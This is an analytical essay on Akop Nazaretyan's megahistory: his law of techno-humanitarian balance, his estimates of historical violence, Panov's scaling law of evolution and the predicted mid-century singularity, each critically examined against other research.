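# Akop Nazaretyan on technological power, restraint and the mid-century singularity

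## Who Nazaretyan was and what he meant by megahistory

Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019) was a Russian-Armenian psychologist who treated the history of the cosmos, of life and of human society as one evolutionary process. He called the study of this process megahistory, or universal history; in English the field is usually called Big History. He is known in the field mainly for his hypothesis of techno-humanitarian balance, according to which a society survives only if its restraint grows with the power of its tools. He also predicted that around the middle of the 21st century, evolution on Earth would collapse, stall or pass into a cosmic phase.

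### A psychologist turns to the universe

Nazaretyan was born on 5 May 1948 and died on 15 February 2019. The dates come from his friend Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University. Panov wrote a memorial article, *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* ("A. P. Nazaretyan and Universal Evolution", 2019), for the journal that Nazaretyan had edited. He went through Nazaretyan's theory again in *Akop Nazaretyan's contributions to the big history research* (2023), for a webinar of the Asian Big History Association.

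Nazaretyan trained and first worked as a psychologist, and much of that work was practical. In *About Akop Nazaretyan with Love*, Osadcheva remembers working with him on political campaigns and many public opinion surveys. In *Akop Nazaretyan passed away* (2019), a collection of messages from colleagues, the historian David Christian recalls that Nazaretyan liked to call himself a "spin doctor". His lectures on aggressive crowds, mass panic and rumours went through three editions between 2001 and 2005. He remained interested in crowds, and when he later explained why powerful societies ruin themselves, he looked first to shared moods, such as the euphoria that follows a run of easy victories.

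According to Panov, Nazaretyan moved from psychology to cosmology because he wanted to know how nature could have produced anything as intricate as the human psyche. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in an isolated system tends to grow. *Intelligence in the Universe* (1991) was his first long answer, and it already contained the balance hypothesis under another name, the "law of evolutionary correlations". *Civilizational Crises in the Context of Universal History* (2001, second edition 2004) tied the great crises of human history to the evolution of life and matter. Panov wrote that when he read it, he felt as if a veil had fallen from his eyes. *Anthropology of Violence* (2007, second edition 2008) contains Nazaretyan's estimates of how many people died by deliberate violence in different centuries.

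*Nonlinear Future* (2013, fourth edition 2017) brings the whole argument together in two parts. The first, on the trends and mechanisms of evolution, starts with human history, "from Olduvai Gorge to Silicon Valley", and then goes back to the Big Bang. The second covers the turning point he expected in mid-century, the threats that come with it, and the kind of worldview that might help civilisation get through it. The title page of the 2013 edition also carries the name of the movement "Russia – 2045". The businessman Dmitry Itskov founded it in 2011 to transfer human personalities into artificial bodies by 2045, a date close to Nazaretyan's turning point.

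He did this later work at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (Nazaretyan, 2017) lists him as a member of the institute's Center for Mega-History and System Forecasting. Ionesov, Akopov and colleagues report in *Nonlinear Personality* that he still headed the center when he died. He was also a professor at Moscow State University, and his publisher's author page, *Nazaretyan, Akop P*, credits him with over 300 scholarly publications.

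### One direction in cosmos, life and society

*Western and Russian Traditions of Big History* (Nazaretyan, 2005) bases megahistory on a comparison of findings from several sciences. Physicists trace a path from a hot plasma of quarks and gluons to star clusters and organic molecules. Biologists trace one from early bacteria to the higher vertebrates and their ecosystems, and archaeologists trace one from chipped pebbles to post-industrial civilisation. Each path leads from more probable arrangements of matter to less probable ones. Nazaretyan called this a "digression from the natural state", where "natural" means what one would expect if things were left to run down. He wrote that the world has been getting "stranger" in this way for some 13 to 15 billion years.

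Nobody could have drawn that line much earlier. The Russian biochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who in the first half of the 20th century described humanity as a force in the Earth's evolution, still thought the universe as a whole was infinite and unchanging. An unchanging universe has no history that human history could be part of. Drawing the line became possible after cosmologists showed that the universe evolves and researchers studying self-organisation worked out how an open system can spontaneously move away from equilibrium and stay there. In Russia and Germany, the theory of such systems is called synergetics.

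Nazaretyan (2018) wrote in *The Polyfurcation Century* that evolution slowed for the first few billion years, until exploding stars scattered heavy elements through space. In his account, it began to speed up about 10 billion years ago, and the acceleration on Earth has followed a regular pattern for the last four billion years.

Nazaretyan conceded that most of the universe has taken no part in this process. Dark matter never formed atoms, few atoms joined organic molecules, living matter is apparently very rare, and only one of the millions of biological families on Earth has reached the social stage. He spoke of a narrowing "cone" of evolution. The direction he describes therefore appears only at the leading edge of evolution and would hardly be noticeable in an average over all matter. He replied that a new structure, however rare, gives the universe as a whole an ability it did not have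 before. Whether the universe itself has a direction, rather than just a small and unusual part of it, depends on how much such rare structures can eventually do, which is why he cared so much about the cosmic prospects of intelligence.

### Why staying alive leads to complexity

Nazaretyan wanted to derive the trend's direction from what systems do at each moment to keep going, and he rejected the idea that someone or something had set the universe a goal. For this derivation he needed the concept of sustainable non-equilibrium.

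A system is in sustainable non-equilibrium if it persists only through constant work against decay. An animal, for example, has to take in energy, repair itself and avoid being eaten, and it needs information to find its way around and anticipate what will happen next. If it does nothing, it dies within days, and its body soon comes into balance with its surroundings. The Soviet biophysicist E. Bauer used the term in the 1930s, and Nazaretyan extended it to societies, arguing that they hold off decay partly through culture.

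An organism or a society keeps itself in order by creating disorder around it. It expands while resources are plentiful, and sooner or later it runs into damage it has done itself. If it cannot move elsewhere, it either degrades or reorganises with more refined means of sustaining itself. These means usually already exist in some marginal form that contributed little under the old conditions. Nazaretyan called this the rule of redundant variety, and it implies that a more varied system has better chances in a crisis.

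His law of delayed dysfunction adds that no such rescue is permanent, because a mechanism that once kept a system stable later becomes a danger to it. Panov's example is farming. On Nazaretyan's reading, hunters at the end of the Old Stone Age had killed off most of the large animals they lived on, and agriculture saved their descendants by feeding far more people from the same land. Populations grew, and by the late Middle Ages European farmers had cleared so much forest and crowded so many people together that agriculture itself caused a severe crisis. This happened thousands of years after agriculture began, with other crises in between.

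Panov derives the law of delayed dysfunction from thermodynamics. A more complex system does more work against decay, so disorder builds up faster around it and the next crisis comes sooner. The derivation is loose, because the second law requires the disorder to go somewhere but not to build up in the habitat the system depends on. The Earth radiates much of it into space as heat. Whether a given way of life ruins its surroundings, and how quickly, has to be established by ecologists and historians, so the support for the law comes from its cases. Panov himself describes the theory as a "rather approximate qualitative picture" that its author built from the available facts.

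Some of those cases are biological, as they must be if life and society share one mechanism. In Panov's version, early single-celled organisms gave off oxygen as waste and eventually poisoned their own environment. More complex cells that could use oxygen had been marginal and now became dominant. He dates the crisis to 1.5 billion years ago, though geologists usually put the first great rise in oxygen at about 2.4 billion. Some of the simple organisms found a third way out by withdrawing to places without oxygen, where their descendants still live, so greater complexity is one of several ways to survive.

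Nazaretyan (2009) wrote in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* that progress is a means of self-preservation, not an aim or a movement "from the worse to the better". Systems that failed to reorganise are gone, so the survivors see their past as a series of advances. Each advance solved a vital problem but produced a harder one, and each involved losses. For instance, as civilisation grows more varied, the diversity of wild animals shrinks. The philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev had complained that belief in progress turns past generations into mere steps towards someone else's happiness. Nazaretyan respected this moral objection, but it loses its force if history has no goal for those generations to serve.

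### Six trends and seven turning points

Nazaretyan at first counted five long-term trends in human history. World population, technological power and the complexity of social organisation have all grown, and he said these three trends are easy to illustrate with figures. The other two need more argument. They are the growing capacity of minds and cultures to hold information, and the improvement of cultural regulation, meaning the values, norms and habits that restrain what people do with their tools. In *Nonlinear Future* he added a sixth, virtualisation. Besides computers, the term covered ideas, doctrines, works of art and scientific findings, which in his view have an ever larger effect on the physical world. It also covered a change in how people compete, in which one way of life replaces another without the removal of the people who had practised it. He saw an early case in the spread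 of farming across Europe, which he thought happened largely because hunters took it up.

The trends advance in jumps, when a society or a whole region finds a way out of an anthropogenic crisis, meaning one it brought on itself. Nazaretyan listed seven such turning points.

| Turning point | His dates | The crisis | The way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palaeolithic revolution | 2.5–1.2 million years ago | First stone tools make killing within the group too easy | Fear of the dead curbs violence; care for the disabled begins |
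| Upper Palaeolithic revolution | 40,000–35,000 years ago | Decline of Neanderthal culture | Fuller speech, rock pictures, more tools of bone and horn |
| Neolithic revolution | 10th–8th millennia BC | Overhunting and conflict between tribes | Farming and herding; warriors exploit farmers instead of killing them |
| Urban revolution | 5th–3rd millennia BC | Bronze tools, rising population, competition for fertile land | Cities, irrigation, writing, first legal documents |
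| Axial revolution | Middle of the 1st millennium BC | Cheap iron weapons and very bloody wars | Critical thinking, individual conscience, universal ideas of good and evil |
| Industrial revolution | 18th–19th centuries AD | Felled forests, epidemics and wars in agricultural Europe | Industry, with more output for the same effort |
| Information revolution (with his own question mark) | From the middle of the 20th century | Weapons a million times more powerful than a century earlier | Computer technology; outcome still open |

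Nazaretyan had better evidence for some crises on his list than for others. For the farming crisis in Europe he could point to deforestation, plague and the Thirty Years' War. For the Neanderthals he wrote that "we have to assume" a deep crisis whose nature is "not quite clear", and he offered two guesses, one about uncontrolled aggression and one about the burning of vegetation. In that case he inferred the crisis from the theory it was supposed to support. He also used the word "global" loosely, admitting that the crisis before the Industrial Revolution was regional in extent but calling it global for its consequences. These problems matter mainly because Panov used dates from Nazaretyan's record of crises and from the geological timescale to calculate how fast evolution has been accelerating.

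### How he differed from Western Big History

David Christian, who coined the term "Big History", was developing the subject in the English-speaking world from the early 1990s, and Joop Goudsblom and Fred Spier taught it in Amsterdam. Like Nazaretyan, they covered the period from the Big Bang to the present. In the 2005 paper Nazaretyan argued that most Western authors thought in terms of equilibrium and explained evolution through matter and energy alone, which reduced mind and culture to by-products of complex matter with no causal role. As a result, he noted, a rich Western university might engage up to twenty professors for one course, from astronomers to political scientists, but no psychologist or philosopher. Amsterdam was an exception and invited a lecturer from Moscow to cover the psychological side.

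Nazaretyan traced his own tradition to Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian physician and philosopher who wrote about non-equilibrium systems in the 1910s. He followed it from Bogdanov through Bauer to the Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine and to Erich Jantsch. Nazaretyan considered Jantsch's *The Self-Organizing Universe* (1980) the first real work of Big History. The book never came out in Russian, but he said it influenced Soviet readers more than Western ones. His Western colleagues told him they had never heard of it.

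Nazaretyan's real disagreement with the Western authors he discusses is about information more than equilibrium. One of them, the American physicist Eric Chaisson, measured complexity by how densely energy flows through a system, and a steady flow of energy keeps a system away from equilibrium. Nazaretyan also granted that Christian's *Maps of Time* (2004) gave far-from-equilibrium states more attention than Christian's earlier work had. Nazaretyan accepted Chaisson's finding and explained it by arguing that complex systems can handle denser flows of energy because they have become "cleverer", with better models of the world and finer control over it. This explanation changes the outlook for the distant future. Christian followed the usual view of astrophysicists, that complexity of the human kind is already near the limit of what the universe can produce and will fade as the stars burn out.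 Nazaretyan thought that no physical law fixes such a limit in advance for a civilisation that keeps learning.

In *Akop Nazaretyan passed away*, Christian remembers "intense disagreements but never any animosity". He says he always pressed his friend on the evolutionary mechanisms behind techno-humanitarian balance, an idea that Christian took many years to understand fully.

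## Why growing technological power requires growing restraint

The evolutionary mechanism that Christian kept questioning starts with animals. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that the more dangerous a species' natural weapons are, the stronger its instinct against killing its own kind. He regretted that humans descend from weakly armed australopithecines and not from lions, whose descendants would have had a stronger instinct against war. Nazaretyan called this match between weapons and instinct the ethological balance and argued that the first toolmakers destroyed it.

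A sharp stone makes a harmless ape dangerous at once, but the instincts that restrain killing take many generations to change. According to Nazaretyan, the early toolmakers of Olduvai Gorge used their choppers to crush one another's skulls, and most groups between ape and human died out because they killed too many of their own members. He thought the survivors were anxious and suggestible, a "herd of neurotics", whose fear that the dead would take revenge made them hesitate to kill companions and led them to look after disabled ones. This fear only partly restored the balance between weapons and restraint. In *The Educational Potential of Synergetrics*, Nazaretyan (2014) added that these groups limited violence among themselves by turning it on outsiders.

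There is little evidence for this story. Archaeologists have found signs that early humans cared for the disabled, but bones cannot show whether the helpers acted from fear of ghosts, affection or some other motive. There is also some evidence against Lorenz's rule. The biologist Edward O. Wilson found that lions and other strong predators kill their own kind more often than humans do, relative to their numbers. Nazaretyan took this as a sign that culture restrains humans better than instinct restrains lions, but it also suggests that the instinct was never as reliable as Lorenz supposed.

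Nazaretyan extended this idea to all of human history in his law of techno-humanitarian balance, which covers a society's means of production as well as its weapons.

### Two relations

He wrote the law down as a fraction, with a second relation beside it:

Sᵢ = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

Sₑ = g(T, …)

- Sᵢ is internal sustainability, a society's ability to avoid catastrophes of its own making.
- Sₑ is external sustainability, its ability to withstand shocks from nature and from other societies.
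- T is technological potential, in production as well as in war. It is always above zero, because Nazaretyan regarded a group without any tools as a herd.
- R is the quality of cultural regulation. He wanted to build it from at least three components: the complexity of social organisation, the amount of information in the culture, and the cognitive complexity of the average person, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions along which someone judges a situation.
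- f₁, f₂ and g are functions that he never specified. His argument requires all three to rise with R or T. The dots stand for other influences on Sₑ.

When T is very low, crude restraints are enough. Nazaretyan's example is the regular infanticide by which some hunting tribes kept their numbers down. When R is far above what T requires, a society can be so stable that it stagnates. He cited Confucian China, where he said inventors used their discoveries for toys and household comforts instead of weapons or machines. A society is in danger when T grows and R does not. Suppose, for illustration, that f₁(R) = R and f₂(T) = T. If a society's technological power doubles while its restraint drops by a fifth, Sᵢ falls to 40% of what it was.

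T appears in both relations with opposite effects. A society with better technology can store food, hold back floods and fight off raiders. Nazaretyan cited statistics showing that advanced countries lose more property but fewer lives in natural disasters than poor countries do. But the same technology multiplies the effect of a ruler's bad decision or a crowd's mood, which makes society, in his phrase, less "fool-proof". He concluded that over the course of history, the threats to societies have come increasingly from within rather than from climate and nomads.

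The relations do not show whether a particular invention makes a society safer overall, because that depends on how much it adds to Sₑ and takes from Sᵢ. In 2014 Nazaretyan wrote that a group of historians, anthropologists, psychologists, biophysicists and mathematicians was working on a single formula to combine them. In 2009 he proposed estimating Sᵢ by the number of catastrophes relative to population, but this measure would have to be inverted, because a society with more catastrophes is less sustainable.

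### From new power to collapse

Nazaretyan thought that a society whose power has outgrown its restraint behaves much like bacteria in a closed dish, which multiply until they suffocate in their own waste. He thought people, unlike bacteria, make things worse by wanting more as soon as they have satisfied a need.

New tools bring easy victories over nature or over neighbours. People begin to feel all-powerful and to see the world as an inexhaustible store of resources. Soon they grow impatient for the next success and develop an appetite for "small victorious wars" against enemies who resist just enough to be interesting. Nazaretyan called this mood catastrophophilia, a term he took from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. His best illustration is Europe before 1914. European armies had lost about 106,000 soldiers in all the colonial wars of the 19th century, while millions of native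 people died, and the public at home had come to think of war as distant. Photographs from August 1914 show happy crowds in the streets of Petrograd, Berlin, Vienna and Paris.

Excitement also makes people think more simply. According to the Yerkes–Dodson law, strong motivation helps with easy tasks and hinders difficult ones. The Russian psychologist Viktor Petrenko found in experiments that strong emotion reduces the number of dimensions along which people distinguish things. Cognitive complexity is the component of R that changes fastest, so R falls while T is rising.

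Sooner or later the expansion reaches a limit, as when the soil gives out or a war goes badly. Nazaretyan drew on the American sociologist James Davies, who found that revolutions usually follow a period of improvement. Expectations keep rising after the means of meeting them have stopped growing. People look for someone to blame, and aggression that no longer has an outlet abroad turns inward. An invasion or an epidemic may then destroy the society, but Nazaretyan compared such events to a virus in an already weakened body.

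The fastest case Nazaretyan knew was a tribe of mountain Khmers who lived by hunting and acquired American carbines during the Vietnam War. They exterminated the game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains, a sequence that takes centuries elsewhere. He admitted that cases like this are artificial, since the weapons came from outside and the tribe skipped several stages of history.

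Most societies on this path perish or decay, but a few find a way out, and their new habits then spread. Nazaretyan thought this selection explains how restraint could accumulate without anyone planning it. He also thought an observer could diagnose a coming crisis from the public mood while the economy was still thriving. But his examples all come from societies that came to harm, and supporting this claim would require also counting the euphoric societies that did not.

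### Iron weapons and the Axial Age

Among his seven turning points, Nazaretyan described the effect of iron in particular detail. Before iron, weapons were made of bronze and were expensive, heavy and fragile. Only small professional armies of very strong men could use them, and each fighter was costly to replace. A commander therefore spared his own men and killed as many of the enemy as he could, usually including the captives. He kept conquered populations obedient by terror and destroyed or carried off the statues of their gods.

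Smiths in the Middle East, Transcaucasia and the eastern Mediterranean began to produce iron in the 12th and 11th centuries BC, and the technique spread to India and China. Iron weapons were cheaper, lighter and more durable than bronze ones, so rulers could arm the whole male population. But the rulers kept the values of the Bronze Age. In carved inscriptions, kings boasted to their gods about the people they had killed and the towns they had burned. According to Nazaretyan, mass armies that fought this way lost men so fast that the most advanced states could not have survived it for long.

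Nazaretyan saw the answer in what the philosopher Karl Jaspers called the Axial Age, the centuries around the middle of the first millennium BC in which Confucius, the Buddha, Socrates and the Hebrew prophets taught. A different view of the enemy emerged along with the new ideas of conscience and universal good and evil. In *The Persians*, Aeschylus presented a war from the enemy's side, which in Nazaretyan's view no earlier work of art had done. Commanders began to measure success by whether they had achieved their purpose, and made more use of spies and propaganda. When Cyrus of Persia took Babylon in 539 BC, he proclaimed that he had come to protect the Babylonians and their gods from their bad king. Jaspers had been puzzled that such similar changes took place from Greece to China at about the same time. Nazaretyan argued that all these societies were responding to the same weapon.

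This explanation is attractive, and the change in what rulers boasted about is real. The Indian emperor Ashoka, whom Nazaretyan lists among the new kind of ruler, had his remorse over a conquest carved in rock. But Nazaretyan's claim that fighting became much bloodier between the 12th and 6th centuries BC is based mainly on the boasts themselves, and kings exaggerate. The dates also fit badly in China, where iron weapons became common only around or after the lifetime of Confucius. The huge conscript armies of the Warring States fought in the two and a half centuries after his death, so the new ethics there came before the worst of the slaughter and did not prevent it.

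### Counting the dead

Nazaretyan needed a measure that would work for any period, and he introduced the bloodshed ratio:

BR = k(Δt) / p(Δt)

Here k is the number of deliberate killings in a period Δt, and p is the population. For long comparisons, Nazaretyan used a century as the period. He calculated k by adding up the victims of war, political repression and everyday violence, and p by adding the numbers of people alive at the beginning, middle and end of the century.

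In *Nonlinear Future* he worked this out for the 20th century. He counted up to 120 million deaths from war, 119 million from repression and 90 million from homicide, then tripled the homicides to 270 million, apparently to allow for unrecorded killings. The total is about 500 million. His three population figures add up to 10.1 billion, so about 5% of the century's people died by violence. That is 5 million deaths a year in an average population of about 3.4 billion, an annual rate of 0.0015.

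For the year 2000 he gave a ratio of only 0.00007, which implies a 19- to 21-fold fall, depending on rounding. But he had tripled the number of homicides for the 20th century and did not triple the 199,000 he used for 2000. Tripling that figure too reduces the fall to about 11-fold. The 199,000 is also far too low. CBS News, citing World Health Organization data, reported that it covers only victims aged 10 to 29 and that about 520,000 people were murdered in 2000. The table shows the effect of each correction, assuming a world population of 6.1 billion.

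| Treatment of homicides | 20th century, per year | Year 2000 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazaretyan's: tripled for the century, 199,000 for 2000 | 0.0015 | 0.00007 | about 20-fold |
| 199,000 tripled as well | 0.0015 | 0.00014 | about 11-fold |
| 520,000, tripled as well | 0.0015 | 0.0003 | about 5-fold |
| 520,000, nothing tripled | 0.001 | 0.00012 | about 8-fold |

Every row still shows a substantial fall, but each compares a century that included two world wars with a single year that had none.

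The estimates for earlier centuries are much less reliable. Nazaretyan put war deaths at about 1% of the population in the 20th century, about the same in the 19th and probably the 18th, and more from the 14th to the 17th. By these figures, the share of people who died in war has hardly changed for three hundred years. He saw a clearer decline in murder, infanticide and other violence outside war, but conceded that these are even harder to count. His percentages for early centuries are also likely to be too high, because his population total leaves out people who were born and died between his three population dates, and there are more such people when lives are short.

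One of Nazaretyan's statistics is almost certainly wrong. He wrote in 2009 that the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed 80–90% of the adult men of Central Europe. Historians usually estimate that the Holy Roman Empire lost between 15% and 40% of its population, with much heavier losses in some districts, and that most of the victims died of disease and hunger. Adult men make up a little over a quarter of a population, so if nearly all of them had died within an overall loss of that size, comparatively few women and children could have died. Plague and famine do not kill in that pattern. The error exaggerates both the crisis that Nazaretyan placed before the Industrial Revolution and the improvement that followed.

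### Has violence really declined?

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from better data. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley estimated in *War Before Civilization* (1996) that a typical tribal society lost about 0.5% of its people to war each year, more than three times Nazaretyan's annual ratio for all violence in the 20th century. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker collected figures from prehistoric burial sites, where violence accounted for about 15% of deaths on average, compared with about 3% worldwide in the 20th century. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's sample is a selection of unusually violent sites.

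Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb raised a different problem in a statistical study of wars over the past two thousand years (2016). Most wars are small, and a few are so large that they account for most of the deaths. With this pattern, the average over any short period is nearly always too low, because the period is unlikely to include one of the largest wars. Seventy years without a world war therefore provide little evidence about the underlying risk. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the intervals between the largest wars. Their argument seriously weakens a comparison between the year 2000 and the century before it. It has less effect on the contrast between tribal societies and modern states, since a high death rate from constant small raids does not depend on a few rare events.

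Silaghi-Dumitrescu (2018), in *Arguable Precedence for the World Wars of the Twentieth Century*, also looked at documented war deaths over about two thousand years and found that they were no larger as a share of population in the 20th century than before. This supports a modest version of Nazaretyan's claim, that war did not become proportionally deadlier even though weapons became vastly more powerful, but it does not establish that the share of people killed declined.

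Figures for recent years are more reliable. The Small Arms Survey (2011) counted 526,000 violent deaths a year between 2004 and 2009, about 10% of them from armed conflict or terrorism. That is an annual ratio of about 0.00008, close to what Nazaretyan gave for 2000. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted roughly 458,000 homicides in 2021. Wars in Ethiopia, Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan have since killed many people, so the share of violent deaths caused by war can change.

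### Whether the hypothesis can fail

Even if violence had certainly declined, that would not prove that growing restraint saved societies from their growing power. Proving it would require measuring R, which Nazaretyan never did. In 2009 he wrote that he and his colleagues were still working out the components of R and the functions f₁ and f₂. He wrote much the same in 2014, and in 2017 he still offered the fraction only as "an initial and rough guide". He also gave no value of Sᵢ below which a society collapses. Without such measurements, we can judge whether a society had enough restraint only by whether it survived, so no outcome could disprove the law.

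Nazaretyan meant the bloodshed ratio to be the independent test, but his prediction shifted. He first expected restraint to roughly cancel the growth of power, keeping the ratio about constant. When his estimates showed it falling, he counted the fall as support. In 2014 he stated the prediction as a share of victims that "did not rise", which fits both outcomes. Temporary rises also fit, because he expected killing to increase during a crisis. A lasting rise over many centuries would still count against him, but the prediction is much weaker than the law. The ratio also measures killing rather than survival, and some of the tribes with the highest death rates in his own comparison lasted for thousands of years.

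Nazaretyan knew about several of these weaknesses. He replied to concerns about the poor data that the Stone Age and the present differ by orders of magnitude, so many inaccuracies can be ignored for now. This is a fair defence of the longest comparison, but it does not help with the centuries in between, where most of his turning points lie. He was more cautious about the law than its name suggests. He wrote that "its universal character remains hypothetical", and he wanted to derive further consequences from it that researchers could try to refute.

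In 2020, after Nazaretyan's death, Alieksieieva and Bogachevska of the National Transport University in Kyiv built and compared two models of how society and technology are related. They based one on Nazaretyan's hypothesis and the other on the ideas of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading figure in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits. On their reading, Nazaretyan assumed that human beings and technology differ in origin, so people must adapt to a foreign environment by restraining themselves, while Bostrom treats technology as part of human nature. They concluded that Bostrom's model worked better because it captures how people and technology change together.

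Such a comparison is mainly about which picture of technology is more convincing, and it leaves open whether unrestrained societies tend to destroy themselves. Its starting point is also doubtful, because in the 2014 paper Nazaretyan defined culture as everything that mediates between people and their surroundings, including tools as well as language, myth and morality. He thought the danger came from one part of culture growing faster than another.

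## The mid-century singularity and its three possible outcomes

Nazaretyan believed that the crises caused by such imbalances have come at ever shorter intervals, and that the evolution of life was accelerating in the same way long before there were people. He relied on figures from the Australian economist Graeme Snooks, Panov, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the idea of a technological singularity. Nazaretyan used "singularity" in a mathematical sense, to mean the date at which a curve fitted to the speed of evolution goes to infinity. He called the nearly vertical end of this curve the Snooks–Panov vertical.

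### How shrinking gaps produce a date

The most explicit of the calculations is Panov's. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed 19 phase transitions, turning points at which life or society reorganised itself after a crisis. The list starts with the origin of life four billion years ago and ends with the information revolution of 1950. Each gap is shorter than the one before by a roughly constant factor, which Panov expressed like this:

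tₙ = t* − T / αⁿ

- tₙ is the date of turning point number n, counting from zero.
- T is the length of the whole period, about four billion years.
- α is the factor by which each gap is shorter than the last.
- t* is the date on which the series converges.

The best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

Infinitely many gaps can fit into a finite time if they shrink fast enough. Panov dated the age of steam and electricity from 1830, 120 years before the information revolution. Dividing 120 by 2.67 repeatedly gives further gaps of about 45, 17, 6 and 2 years, so the next turning points would fall in 1995, 2012, 2018 and 2020. The gaps never reach zero, but together they add up to 120 / (2.67 − 1), or about 72 years, so the infinite series of revolutions would be over by 2022.

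This date differs from Panov's 2004 because it is calculated from only one gap. The limit depends mostly on the latest entries. If the steam age began in 1800, the same calculation would give 2040, but moving the origin of life by a hundred million years would make almost no difference.

The fit is also looser than it looks on a graph. The table compares some of Panov's dates with the dates his formula gives when T is exactly four billion years.

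| Turning point | Panov's date | Date from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 1.5 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 570 million years ago | 560 million years ago |
| End of the dinosaurs | 66 million years ago | 79 million years ago |
| First hominids | 4–5 million years ago | 11 million years ago |
| Farming | 9,000–12,000 years ago | 30,000 years ago |
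| Start of the Middle Ages | AD 500 | about AD 400 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | about 1920 |

Panov's own fit also adjusts T, which spreads the errors more evenly. But on a scale from decades to billions of years, even a threefold error is hard to see.

Nazaretyan called this pattern a "logarithmic law" because the turning points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time left before t*. Each gap between turning points takes up a fixed share, about 63%, of the time left when it begins. When the time left falls to a tenth, turning points come ten times as often, so their frequency is proportional to 1 / (t* − t). Plotted against ordinary time, this frequency is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t*. An exponential curve also keeps getting steeper, but it is finite at every date.

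### Did the three authors agree?

In the 2017 paper, Nazaretyan wrote that the researchers had extrapolated the curve and come to a "unanimous" result, around the middle of the 21st century. Andrey Korotayev, who models long-term social change at HSE University in Moscow, checked this claim in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025) and found it wrong. He points out that Snooks estimated that life accelerates by a factor of three but never calculated a singularity. Kurzweil named 2045, but he believed the acceleration was exponential and did not get the date by extending a hyperbola. Panov extended the curve and got a limit of 2004.

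Only two dates remain, and Kurzweil's, the one near mid-century, does not come from the curve. When Nazaretyan published the claim in 2017, Panov's central date was 13 years in the past, and his margin of error extended only two years into the future.

### Collapse, standstill or a cosmic phase

Since nothing real can change infinitely fast, Nazaretyan concluded that the pattern of the last four billion years had to end. He expected a break within decades, comparable to the origin of life. He called it a polyfurcation, a point at which a system can develop in several directions, and used the term "attractors" for the states the system may then tend towards.

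The simple attractor is collapse. Civilisation breaks down, the biosphere degrades without people, and Earth becomes an ordinary lifeless body like the Moon or Mars. This could take days or millennia, depending on what goes wrong. Nazaretyan (2013), in *Середина XXI века* ("The Middle of the 21st Century"), remarked that such scenarios are easy to write and quite plausible.

In the horizontal attractor, civilisation stays at the highest complexity it can reach. Its population might, for example, withdraw into virtual reality. Nazaretyan could not say what would keep such a society stable, and he compared it to the "bright communist tomorrow" of Soviet propaganda. He thought it could only be a temporary compromise, because the physical processes of decay would continue and eventually end it.

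In the vertical attractor, complexity keeps growing and intelligence begins to affect the universe on a large scale. Nazaretyan found this future the hardest to describe, and compared the difficulty to explaining farming to hunters who have no words for it. He based his confidence that it is possible on the psychology of problem-solving, in which what looks like a fixed constant in one model of a problem often becomes something people can control in a wider model. Engineers have solved hundreds of supposedly impossible tasks this way without breaking any law of physics. That is a good reason to distrust hasty claims of impossibility, but it doesn't show that every limit can be overcome.

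(He called the last two attractors "strange", a term mathematicians use for the intricate shapes that chaotic systems trace out. He did not show that his futures have this property, so the word is best taken as a metaphor.)

Even the hopeful outcome involves the end of what Nazaretyan called "biological" man, which he expected this century in any case. He thought the minds that carried evolution further would probably combine living tissue with machines. In his account, groups of neurons that produce fear and anger become easier to excite when they go unused for a long time, so people start looking for conflict. A partly artificial brain might escape this cycle and make people more peaceful. By 2017 he was less sure, and suspected that even man–machine minds might need an enemy to hold their groups together.

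Nazaretyan dismissed a war between people and cyborgs as good cinema but implausible. He argued that the human mind is already artificial, since language and culture shape even simple sensations. He also held that intelligence and morality are not separate, because intelligence has survived only where restraint kept up with power. He saw no reason why this history should be lost when intelligence moves to a new material.

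This reply relies too heavily on techno-humanitarian balance. Selection among societies happens when unrestrained ones perish, often after destroying their neighbours. A new kind of mind would not have gone through that selection itself. Even if a powerful mind without restraint must eventually destroy itself, it could do people great harm first.

Nazaretyan believed that life and society could have collapsed or stalled at almost every earlier turning point. They took the vertical path each time, but he did not find this record reassuring, because nobody would be here to discuss it if they hadn't. He summed up the choice by asking whether the children now being born are "potential gods" or a "generation of suicides".

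### How much the curve proves

The argument for a break on this scale depends on how well the turning points were chosen. Panov admitted that there is "no exact method" for choosing them and offered his list as a proposal for discussion. Sergei Tsirel of the St Petersburg Mining Institute quotes a letter in which Panov explains that his criteria were Nazaretyan's. To qualify, a transition had to resolve a crisis that the dominant form of life or economy had caused by its own activity, so a crisis caused by a chance meteorite impact did not count. The form that took over had to exist already on the margins, and the previously dominant form had to survive in a lesser role.

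Nazaretyan then used the regularity of the series to argue that the great crises had internal causes. Continents drifted, meteorites fell and volcanoes erupted, he wrote, yet the transitions followed "as if there were a schedule". But Panov had chosen the transitions on the assumption that they were internally caused. One of them also fits the criteria badly, since most geologists attribute the end of the dinosaurs to an asteroid.

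Tsirel (2020), in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз* ("Big History and Singularity as Metaphors, Hypotheses and Forecast"), calls the criteria excellent but doubts that the events meet them. He writes that the self-made crisis is at best a plausible hypothesis for every entry. James Watt improved the steam engine because England was short of wood and the existing pumps were inefficient, problems that hardly amount to a crisis of world civilisation.

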